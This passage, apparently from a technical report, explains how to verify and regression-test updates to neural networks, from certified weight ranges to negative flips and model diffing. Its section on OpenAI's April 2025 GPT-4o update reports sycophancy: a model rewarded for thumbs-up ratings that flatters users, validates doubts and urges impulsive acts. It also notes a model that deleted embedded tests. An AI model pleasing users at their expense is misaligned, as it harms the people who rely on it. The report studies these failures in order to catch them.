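Strict limits on rare errors require far more images. The SMIRK detector may raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of images, but the margin for 10,000 images is 15 times as large. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points would take about 2.3 million images, and the detector would meet the limit only if the sample contained no errors. An exact calculation for rare events needs only about 4,600 images, provided that no network in the box could raise a false alarm on any of them. Both calculations assume that future images come from the same population as the sample. If e-scooters become more common on the roads, the certificate no longer applies to the images the car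 encounters.

### Why the certificates cover so few layers

The experiments used small networks or small parts of large ones. For handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a network with two filter layers of eight filters each and one further layer. For small photographs, they used ResNet18, a standard image network, but updated and certified only its last layer. They also certified a single layer that used the frozen outputs of commercial language models to detect hate speech. On the digits, learning two tasks in turn took 43 seconds, including 13 for the box, while ordinary training took 16. Accuracy was generally competitive with methods that offer no guarantee.

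The bounds loosen with depth because computing a separate range for each unit ignores how the units depend on each other. Suppose a unit's output lies between 1 and 2, the next layer copies it into units a and b, and the layer after that computes a − b. The true result is always 0, but the two ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. To keep the final ranges narrow, the search has to give the early layers tiny ranges, which nearly freezes them.

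The manufacturer could therefore probably certify changes to the detector's last layer, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into scores. If those features don't separate a rider from a person on foot, no update inside the box will meet the new requirement.

*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the connections by carrying a variable for each uncertain weight through the network. Given an image and a range for each weight, it checks whether any choice of weights in those ranges could change the label. It describes the changed layer's output exactly if only one layer varies, and overestimates the possible outputs if several do. It verified up to 60% more images than earlier methods. The researchers designed it for hardware faults that disturb weights, but the same check would apply to a small update. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) includes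 the method in a general verification tool, which also has a probabilistic mode for problems too large for a full proof.

### Repairs that stay inside a region of inputs

A different approach guarantees the new behavior for certain inputs and proves that the others keep the old one. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents an early method that guarantees only the new behavior. It uses linear programming to find the smallest change to a single layer that corrects every listed input, or reports that no such change exists. The new weights also apply to every other input, so the outputs for those inputs may change too.

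*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) leaves the weights alone and adds a small patch network. Its method, REASSURE, relies on units that output zero for negative sums. All inputs that switch on the same units form a linear region, in which the whole network is a linear function. REASSURE finds the region that contains a faulty input and computes the smallest linear correction that makes the whole region meet the requirement. It also builds a second function that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. The patch feeds both into more units of the same kind. Inside the region, these units pass the correction on unchanged. Where the second function is 0, their sums can't be positive, so they output zero.

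Their own example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the output must stay between 0 and 2:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

At (0.9, 0.9) the output is 2.6, which is too high. Both units are on, so in this region f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Adding the correction −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7 and reduces the highest output in the region from 3 to 2. At (0.1, 0.3) both units are off, so the patch adds zero and the output stays at 0.

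Fu and Li prove that, if the edge of the patch is steep enough, a repair can change outputs only in the repaired linear region and the regions that touch it. A neighboring region that met the requirement before the repair still meets it. The repaired region and its neighbors are therefore an upper limit on the impact set, as a slice is for a code change.

The comparison covered four methods on a handwritten-digit network with 98.0% accuracy. Each method had to correct 100 misclassified test images. The last column gives the average change in output over the training and test images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

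| Method | Test accuracy after repair | Average change in output |
|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 99.0% | 0.0011 |
| Retraining on all the data | 99.0% | 0.0084 |
| Single-layer repair | 96.1% | 0.0916 |
| Fine-tuning on the faulty images | 81.9% | 0.2383 |

The test set contains 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images alone account for REASSURE's gain of one percentage point. The repair was precise, but this result doesn't show that it helped with other misread digits. A new requirement for e-scooter riders has to cover riders the engineers have never photographed, and a patch around each stored picture wouldn't cover them.

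Patches for large images also add many weights, because the number added grows with the number of input values times the number of boundaries of the region. A 640 by 480 pixel color image has 921,600 input values, so each boundary would need roughly that many weights. For AlexNet, an older image network with about 60 million weights, Fu and Li therefore started the patch at a late layer. This keeps the repair local among the internal signals at that layer, but there is no longer a guarantee about which images it affects. After they repaired 50 images, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

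Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repair a network on a small neighborhood around each image, made up of all versions in which no pixel differs by more than a set amount. They train a patch network for each neighborhood, using a verifier's bound on the worst error as the training loss. When the loss reaches zero, the repaired network is provably correct on the whole neighborhood. Ordinary code checks which neighborhood an input belongs to and switches on the matching patch. The method also uses a rule of thumb to choose patches for inputs outside the neighborhoods, to make the network more robust there. This may help those inputs, but it means their outputs can change, so the impact set is no longer limited to the neighborhoods, as it would be if all other inputs ran without a patch.

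Newer work extends the proofs to other kinds of requirement, such as fairness. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) repairs networks that treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute. In tests, the repair generalized to as much as 93.16% of the entire input space. It guarantees the new behavior, but not that the decisions otherwise stay the same.

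### Proving that the old and new networks agree

Differential verification takes two trained networks and a region of inputs, and bounds how far their outputs can differ on any input in that region. Analyzing each network separately gives loose bounds. Suppose an update changes a weight from 1.00 to 1.01, and the input to that weight lies between 0 and 10. The old output lies between 0 and 10 and the new one between 0 and 10.1. Comparing these ranges shows only that the outputs differ by at most about 10, although the real difference is never more than 0.1.

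*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a tool that tracks the difference itself. Its successor, *NeuroDiff* (2020), uses formulas in place of plain ranges at more steps, which gives tighter bounds. The rule for a layer with old weights W₁ and new weights W₂ is:

new difference = W₁ · (difference so far) + (W₁ − W₂) · (input to the new layer)

In the example, both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at 0. The layer then adds −0.01 times a number between 0 and 10, which puts the difference between −0.1 and 0. If the next weight changes from 2.00 to 2.01, the size of the difference becomes at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10.1 = 0.301. In this case, the bound is exact.

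Units that can switch off make the calculation harder. The difference between the two networks passes through a unit unchanged if the unit is on in both, and becomes zero if it is off in both. If the unit could be on or off within the input region, the method may have to overestimate the difference. When the final bound is too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the region in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

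Teuber, Kern and colleagues built a faster tool of this kind, VeryDiff, in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). It represents possible values as a zonotope, a center plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1, which preserves many of the connections between values that plain ranges lose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a worked example with two copies of one network. Tracking the difference between the copies proves that it is exactly zero, while analyzing each copy separately accumulates errors.

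The team tested VeryDiff with a limit of two minutes per question on an ordinary desktop processor. One set of 306 questions used aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and five layers of 50 units. The new version of each network had 5% to 30% of its units removed, and the question was whether any output could differ by more than 0.05. VeryDiff proved agreement in 150 cases and found a counterexample in 153. α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, proved agreement in 121 and found a counterexample in 150. On 701 questions about handwritten digit networks, VeryDiff proved agreement in 352 cases and α,β-CROWN in 175, though α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples (110 compared with 62). The largest network tested had three layers of 1,024 units.

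Two networks whose outputs agree within 0.05 can still choose different labels when two classes are almost tied. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences didn't help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. They therefore propose a weaker property, requiring the same class only where the old network's confidence is at least a chosen level c. If the confidences come from softmax, the old network's top score then exceeds every other score by at least ln(c / (1 − c)). At 90% confidence this gap is at least about 2.2, so the label can't change if every score moves by less than 1.

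On networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved this property in 77 of the benchmark's 1,600 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18, but the property may be false in many of the others. The cases use boxes of up to three standard deviations in each of the 16 inputs, so they can cover large parts of the input space, not only the areas around stored examples. If a manufacturer could prove this kind of agreement, it would need to retest only the uncertain images, which probably include many e-scooter riders.

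The input regions in the digit tests are much smaller. Each contains a stored image and all versions of it in which the pixels change slightly or a few chosen pixels change freely. Such a proof could show that the new detector gives the same result as before for the picture of the man with the umbrella, even with some camera noise, but it wouldn't cover the next frame, after he has taken a step.

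Teuber and colleagues report that the method's speed advantage may shrink as the weights of the two networks move apart, so it suits light fine-tuning better than retraining from scratch. They prove that deciding whether two networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. They also note that the available tools for comparing networks do not rigorously account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

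*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refines such bounds by splitting the problem according to whether the difference between two matching units is positive or negative. On 817 problems, its tool, SABRE, beat tools that split on individual units. However, SABRE compares two runs of one network on similar inputs, not an old version with a new one. *SimCert* (2026) compares an original network with a compressed version, but its certificate is probabilistic, so it doesn't cover every input.

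### Reusing an old proof

If the manufacturer already has a proof about the old network, it may not have to start the new proof from scratch. Many verifiers work by branch and bound. They first compute bounds for the whole problem. If the bounds are inconclusive, they split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unit is on and one where it is off, because each case is easier to bound. They keep splitting, which builds a tree of cases, until they have proved every case or found a real counterexample.

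Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, observed that a slightly changed network often needs almost the same tree of splits. Their tool, IVAN, starts from the old tree and removes splits that helped little. In a small example, proving the updated network takes nine bound calculations from scratch and three with IVAN. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting again on networks for digits and small photographs, and 3.8 times as fast on aircraft networks.

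IVAN reuses the earlier proof's division into cases but recomputes the bounds of every remaining case with the new weights. The result is therefore correct even if the old division works poorly for the new network. IVAN makes rechecking faster, but it doesn't identify checks that engineers can skip.

Incremental verification generally assumes that the original and updated networks have the same structure and similar weights, according to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025). Adding an output for a new class, such as wheelchair users, would change the structure and violate this assumption.

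*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes two situations in which engineers can keep earlier results. If the first proof covered a range for each weight, it still holds for any update inside those ranges. If only the last layer changes, the bounds for all earlier layers remain valid and the verifier recomputes only the last layer. Fine-tuning the last layer is therefore the one common update for which engineers can identify a small part of the proof to redo, similar to the short list of affected modules in the planner.

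Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store combinations of unit states that the verifier has shown to be impossible, and skip them in later queries. This made a series of related queries up to 1.9 times as fast. Reuse is valid only if the network is unchanged and the new query covers no additional inputs or forbidden outputs. It isn't valid after an update, because a stored combination may have become possible. A stricter requirement also prevents reuse, even if the weights stay the same, because it forbids more outputs.

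### Why limits on the update don't limit behavior

A manufacturer that buys its detector from a supplier may want proof of how the supplier changed it. Cryptographic protocols from 2026 let a company prove that a released model differs from a trusted base model only by a declared type of update, without revealing the weights. The company can declare a limit on the norm (length) of the weight change, its rank, or the number of weights changed (its sparsity). The proof's size depends on the structure of the update, not the number of weights. A prototype handled fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

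Each of these limits restricts the weight change but still allows large changes in behavior. A weight change with a small norm can greatly change the output, as in the linear model with a million inputs, and a low-rank adapter can change the output for almost every input. A sparse update can also have a large effect. If the detector adds a constant to its e-scooter score, raising that constant far enough makes it report an e-scooter rider wherever it would have reported a pedestrian.

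Fu and Li measured such damage with an existing method that finds the smallest output-layer weight change needed to correct a digit classifier's answers on a few chosen images. Correcting 5 images reduced accuracy on the ordinary test images from 96.8% to 57.1%, and correcting 25 reduced it to 6.7%. Although the method kept the weight change small, it did not limit how much the outputs for other images could change.

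A certified limit on the update is still useful for traceability because it would confirm which base model an adapter belongs to, a record that is often wrong or missing for public adapters. It can also complete a proof about behavior. If a certified box extends at least 0.01 in each direction from every current weight, and the supplier proves that the weight change has a length of at most 0.01, then the new weights lie inside the box. The manufacturer would know that the old requirement still holds without seeing the weights. In practice, the narrowest range in the box sets the allowed length, and early layers often have ranges of almost zero width. A proof that the supplier changed only the last layer would help more, because the narrow ranges in the other layers would no longer matter.

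### The statement that a proof requires

Every proof about a network's behavior starts from a formal statement. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual form:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

X is a set of inputs, and ψ is a property of the output. For the aircraft networks, engineers can write both down. For example, Fu and Li repaired a network so that it advises "strong right" whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The inputs are positions and an angle, so X is a range of values for each. They repaired all 87 faulty regions in about 2.5 seconds.

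The e-scooter requirement has no such statement, because nobody can define a rider in pixel values. Teuber and colleagues point out that agreement with an old network is easier to formalize, since the old network serves as the specification. This works for an update that shouldn't change any behavior, such as compression. After a requirement changes, the old detector is a valid specification only for the off-target images, and separating them from the target images again requires defining a rider in pixel values. The manufacturer could prove agreement around individual stored images that people have labelled off-target, but not for off-target images in general.

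A locally invariant domain avoids the problem because its guarantee is about an error rate on labelled images. The 7% limit on missed pedestrians within 50 meters fits this form. With 10,000 suitable images and β = 0.01, the worst-case miss rate on the sample must be at most 5.5%. Engineers have to express each old requirement this way and revise it before computing the box. The old rule counted a rider labelled "pedestrian" as correct. If these labels stay in the data, the box will tend to preserve the behavior the manufacturer wants to change.

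The current detector doesn't meet the new requirement that at most 2% of riders be reported as pedestrians. A locally invariant domain must contain the current weights, so the manufacturer can't yet compute a box for this requirement. It would instead compute a box for the old requirements, fine-tune on e-scooter images while keeping the weights inside it, and test the result against the new limit. The certificate doesn't guarantee that any weights in the box will pass. If none do, engineers can loosen an old limit where the safety argument allows it, or leave the box and lose the proof that the old requirements still hold.

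## Which tests must be rerun after an update?

Proofs that an old and a new network agree cover only small networks or small regions of inputs, so a manufacturer that updates a camera-based detector still relies on tests. After the change to the planner's table, the engineer reran only four of the twelve tests. After a weight update, the rule that made this safe requires rerunning every test that runs the network.

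### When engineers can skip a test

Regression test selection means running only the tests that a change can affect. A selection tool records which parts of the program each test depends on. After a change, it selects every test that depends on a changed part and any new tests, as *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) describes. *When Automated Program Repair Meets Regression Testing* (2021) calls a selection safe if it includes every test that the changed code may affect. As in the planner, all other tests give the same results as before if nothing else has changed, such as a library or the timing of another task.

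Recording dependencies in finer detail lets engineers skip more tests but takes more analysis. Many tools record dependencies by class, a group of related functions and data. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (2016) suggests going further, so that if a change affects only one branch of a condition, engineers need to rerun only the tests that entered that branch.

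The safety of test selection comes from the dependency analysis, so even a good guess can't replace it. Many AI coding tools instead ask a language model which tests relate to an edit. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this unsound because the model may leave out a test that would have revealed a regression.

For the pedestrian detector, every test image depends on the weight file, and the update changes that file, so the tool selects every image. Recording dependencies on individual weights doesn't help, because every image uses largely the same weights. The update may leave the output unchanged on many images, but an engineer has to run the new network on all the images to find them, which means rerunning the tests.

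Engineers can still skip planner tests that supply their own list of road users, because these tests never run the detector. If a switch controls when an adapter runs, they can also skip the images that don't activate the adapter.

Engineers can usually rerun a detector on every stored image, since at 50 images per second it gets through 10,000 in under four minutes. Tests that need new labels, road trials or people to grade long answers are expensive, so engineers have to choose among them, with no guarantee that the tests they skip would still pass.

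### Regressions behind a better average

Suppose the manufacturer tests both versions of the detector on the same 10,000 images. The old version gets 9,500 right and the new one 9,550.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,400 | 100 |
| **Old version wrong** | 150 | 350 |

Accuracy rose by half a percentage point because the update corrected the model's answers on 150 images and introduced errors on 100 others. These new errors are called negative flips, and the average accuracy doesn't show them separately. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases, here 1%. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 1.05%, so published rates are not always comparable.

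After a requirement change, engineers have to count flips against the new labels. If they used the old labels, every rider the new version recognizes would look like a regression.

McNemar's test, the standard paired test, checks whether the average really improved by using only the flips and leaving out the 9,750 images that both versions got right or both got wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the 250 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 150 to 100 would occur only about 0.2% of the time. If the manufacturer had tested the versions on two separate sets of 10,000 images, a difference of at least half a point would arise by chance about 10% of the time. Pairing therefore gives much stronger evidence from the same number of images per version.

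The result supports the claim that the new detector is more accurate on average, but it doesn't make the 100 regressions acceptable. Engineers can also apply the test to part of the data. If 14 of the flips are on images of children and 12 of those are negative, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. However, checking 50 such groups at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average.

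Negative flips are common in practice. Retraining the same network with a different random seed is enough to cause them. In *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025), this produced an average regression rate of 1.53% on small image sets. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments. The upgrade was still a clear improvement, because going back to Llama 3 would have lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments.

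### Which cases to label first

A negative flip can occur only where the two versions give different answers, so engineers can run both versions on unlabelled images and label only the disagreements. In the example, the versions disagree on all 250 flips and may also disagree on any of the 350 images they both get wrong, so engineers need at most 600 labels to find all 100 regressions. This method is as safe as test selection for code, but only for images in the collection. It is less useful for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

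With a million recorded images, the same rates would produce up to 60,000 disagreements, and engineers may have to rank them. The simplest rankings use only the new network's uncertainty. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored each image by 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. An image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.18, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, so people label the second image first. Labelling stops when the share of errors among recent labels falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding an error.

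On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one network misclassified 1,196 of 10,000 images. The method found 945 of these errors with 2,348 labels, while labeling the same number of randomly chosen images would have found about 280. Across all the networks and datasets, it found 65% to 84% of the errors with 9% to 31% of the labels. Stopping only after 100 correct answers in a row raised the share of errors found in the CIFAR-10 example from 79% to 98.8%, but required 5,610 labels.

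*MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) uses the outputs of both the old and new networks to predict the new version's errors. It trains a small model to do this, on the reasoning that fine-tuning has probably moved the boundary between classes wherever the outputs differ. The tests covered 68 fine-tuned image classifiers, with labels for 1% to 10% of the test images. On moderately distorted images, the method closed on average 28% to 33% of the gap between the best rival method and a perfect choice. If the best rival found 70 errors with 100 labels, for example, closing 30% of the gap would mean finding 79. The method looks for errors of any kind, including those the old version also made, so these results don't measure how many regressions it would miss.

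Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked specifically for negative flips in updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They flagged the 10% of inputs that seemed most at risk. One signal was the new model's confidence in its own answer. Others compared the two versions, for example by how much lower a probability the old model assigned to the new model's answer. The table shows the percentage of all negative flips that were among the flagged inputs. Flagging at random would catch about 10%.

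| Update | Task | Confidence | Comparison of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | School math | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Programming (MBPP) | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Programming (HumanEval) | 0.0 | 29.4 |

No signal was best everywhere, and even the better one in each case missed at least 60% of the flips. The counts are also small, since 29.4% on HumanEval is 5 of 17 flips. Sheng and Lu chose which signals to compare after seeing the results, so an engineer with a new update wouldn't know which signal to trust.

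Confidence ranked a flip above a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time (guessing would give 50%) on multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly. This requires knowing which old answers were right. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because the new model is also unsure about questions that neither version can answer.

Ranked cases can't be used directly to estimate accuracy because they can contain too many errors to be representative. The model misclassified about 40% of the images that AdaStop labelled, compared with 12% of the whole set. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) recommends surprising inputs for finding errors in classifiers and diverse inputs for estimating performance, so a manufacturer that wants to do both needs to select two sets of inputs.

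### Slices, fixed cases and searches for disagreement

Testing by slice means grouping the test cases and comparing the versions within each group, as the SMIRK team did for running pedestrians and children. Muse, Briand and colleagues formed the groups automatically in *CASPER* (2026) for an AI agent that repairs software. They divided 500 repair tasks into 52 slices of 5 to 16 tasks on which the agent behaved similarly. When they replaced the agent's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.5, the agent solved 76.8% of the tasks, up from 71.4%, but it did worse on 7 of the 52 slices.

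Muse and colleagues' method runs a few tasks from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have regressed. A score measures how early the slices that actually regressed appear in the ranking. With one task per slice, the method scored 0.47, compared with 0.41 for a random order. With four tasks per slice, it scored 0.60 but required running 208 of the 500 tasks. They also reported the best of 12 configurations, which they chose using the same results.

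The count of seven regressed slices needs caution too, because one additional failure was enough to count a slice as regressed. The method also builds slices in which the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed, and a slice where the old version had no failures can only stay the same or get worse.

Critical test cases should be rerun regardless of their ranking. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a small, frozen set of tests that covers the main uses and every failure seen before. These tests run automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. The comparison of outputs checks for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and ignores changes in wording.

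Such a set reliably catches the regressions it was written for. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 kept all the small tests embedded in the Python code it was given, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them. A single fixed case would have revealed the change, but only if somebody had thought to include it. The detector's manufacturer would add a case showing the man with the umbrella at dusk.

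Fuzzing automatically generates new inputs to find ones that cause failures. DRfuzz, a tool from 2023, repeatedly alters stored images, favoring the kinds of alteration that have already produced images the old network classifies correctly and the new one doesn't. *DiffGAN* (2024) compared a newer generator with an adapted version of DRfuzz that kept every disagreement between two models. It used DRfuzz because that tool had produced more such inputs than another tool, DiffChaser.

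The number of images a fuzzer finds doesn't show how often the two versions would disagree on the road. People also have to look at the images to decide which version was right.

### How many cases are enough?

If a system has no failures in n independent test cases, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. This is the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

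(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A detector that makes no mistakes on 300 images therefore has a failure rate of at most about 1%. To support a limit of 0.1%, such as SMIRK's limit on false alarms, the manufacturer needs 3,000 images without a failure. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives the 4,600 images mentioned for certificates.

The new e-scooter requirement allows the detector to report at most 2% of riders within 50 meters as pedestrians. The manufacturer could show that the detector complies by testing it on 150 riders with no mistakes. One mistake raises the bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of riders tested, so the manufacturer would need 237 riders. With two mistakes it would need 315.

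Engineers can also use the rule to decide how many cases to test. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a regression that affects 2% of a slice, they need about 150 cases from that slice, or about 7,500 cases for 50 slices. The slices in the software-repair study had at most 16 tasks, far too few to rule out regressions of this size.

The same method can bound how often the two versions disagree, without labels. If they give the same answer on each of 10,000 randomly chosen images, they disagree on at most about 0.03% of such images.

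All these figures assume that the test cases are independent and drawn at random from the conditions of use. Three thousand video frames showing ten riders are closer to ten cases than to 3,000. Fuzzed images, ranked images and hand-picked critical cases are not random samples, so 40 critical cases that all pass do not justify a bound of 7.5%. If engineers keep correcting the detector until it passes the test set, they need new images to make the same claim.

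### Training the new version to keep old answers

Engineers can also reduce the number of regressions before testing. In distillation, a network learns to imitate the outputs of another network. To reduce negative flips, the new version imitates the old one, especially on the examples that the old one got right:

loss = error on the labels + λ · Σ (α + β · c) · distance(old outputs, new outputs)

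The sum runs over the training examples, and c is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong. Raising β protects correct answers more strongly, and λ sets the weight of the whole term.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, compared such methods for networks that must learn new classes, as the detector would if it had to report wheelchair users separately. The old network was trained to recognize 500 classes of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the new one all 1,000. The table converts their rates into images broken and fixed per 10,000 test images of the old classes.

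| Training method | Broken | Fixed | Error on all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 915 | 630 | 32.9% |
| Distillation from the old network | 755 | 512 | 34.7% |
| Distillation from eight new networks and the old one | 761 | 588 | 32.1% |
| Ricci and colleagues' method | 609 | 696 | 32.8% |

Distillation from the old network broke 160 fewer images, but it also fixed 118 fewer and raised overall error by 1.8 percentage points. A version with a different distance measure did not raise overall error but still broke 809 images.

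Ricci and colleagues add a constant to the scores of the new classes during training. With a constant of 1.5, an image of an old class is classified correctly only if its correct class scores more than 1.5 above every new class. Removing the constant after training leaves the old classes with a safety margin. On its own, this would make the network worse at the new classes, so the method also distills from the old network and from a second network trained normally on all the classes. Training the second network takes additional compute. The method did better than the alternatives, but 6% of the old-class images still went from correctly to incorrectly classified.

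For an update without new classes, a training penalty in *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* cut the average regression rate after a change of random seed from 1.53% to 0.69%. Engineers can also average the old and new weights, as *RAGFlip* (2026) notes with a citation, or keep the old version running and choose between the two answers. Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old model and sending it the flagged 10% of inputs. The old model also got some inputs wrong that the new one had right, so only Gemma's update, of the three in the table above, showed a clear net gain (1.8 points).

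All these methods preserve the predictions that the old version got right according to the labels, so the e-scooter images need their new labels before training starts. Otherwise the distillation term would train the new detector to keep classifying riders as pedestrians.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning its responses were aimed at pleasing users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions among the effects.

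The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, its safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. The stored tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it because the users' response was positive.

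The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI did not use any test of sycophancy to decide on releases, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related behavior. Rerunning every test or ranking the tests better therefore could not have helped. The user trial was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn.

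OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a release over problems with deception, personality or other behavior, even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' judgment. In some cases, volunteers will try a new version before general release. OpenAI accepts that it will discover some problems only when people use the model.

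## How can unexpected changes be found?

Regression tests cover only behavior that someone thought to test, which is why OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Researchers have therefore developed methods that compare an old and a new model without a list of expected differences. They call this model diffing, after the diff tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed.

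### Comparing the answers of two models

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, present a pipeline that takes two models and a collection of prompts and returns a list of differences in plain English. It works in five steps:

1. A program groups prompts on similar topics. One group might contain unfinished sentences about actors.
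2. Both models answer the prompts under the same settings. The program sets aside some prompts from each group, with their answers, for step 4.
3. A strong language model (GPT-5) reads 20 answers from each model and writes a hypothesis of up to 100 words about how they differ.
4. A cheaper language model reads the hypothesis and one of the answers set aside. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old model. It rates 80 to 400 answers per hypothesis.
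5. A statistical test keeps the hypotheses whose ratings separate the two models better than chance.

The AUC measures separation as the probability that a random answer from the old model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the old model's answers get ratings of 80, 70 and 40 and the new model's get 60, 30 and 20, the old model's answer has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

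To limit false alarms across up to 135 groups of prompts, the pipeline uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the M hypotheses by p-value, the probability of so good a result by chance, and finds the largest i for which:

pᵢ ≤ (i / M) · 0.05

The procedure accepts the hypotheses with the smallest p-values, using a threshold that depends on how many it accepts. With 135 hypotheses, the p-value must be below 0.0004 if only one is accepted, while the largest p-value must be below 0.015 if 40 are accepted. On average, at most about 5% of the accepted hypotheses are chance findings, or two out of 40. The language models in the pipeline cost about $0.09 per hypothesis.

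To test the pipeline on known changes, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, to answer as a given persona, such as a Buddhist or a supporter of gun rights. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas, searching for each persona using only prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one group of prompts produced an accepted hypothesis that described the planted persona. On average, 65% of the groups did.

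The perfect score is a lenient measure because one match in 35 groups was enough. The language model that judged the matches also disagreed with human raters on about a fifth of a sample, about as often as the raters disagreed with each other. Recovery varied between personas, and only 10% of the groups revealed opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model rarely expressed it even when instructed to. An instruction that affects most answers is also easier to detect than many side effects of training.

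### Results on three real updates

Pope and colleagues then compared three updated models with their originals. The first was a version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The second was Llama 3 8B after ten factual edits with ROME. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed the test, averaged over three runs.

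| Update | Statements about personality and values (135 tested) | Unfinished sentences about people and groups (50 tested) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model reasoned step by step, as expected. It also rejected harmful statements more consistently, and it more often described itself as an AI that needs human supervision. The team suggests that it learned these behaviors from DeepSeek-R1 along with the reasoning.

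The edited model began to mention places in the same region as those in the edits. One edit said that Abel Seyler, an 18th-century theater director, lived in Tirana, Albania, when he died. Another placed a man's death in Tajikistan. When asked to finish sentences about entertainers, the edited model often described them as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human rights awards, with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The hypothesis describing this change had an AUC of 0.88 on prompts from the same group but 0.56 on other groups, so a test with different prompts could easily have missed it.

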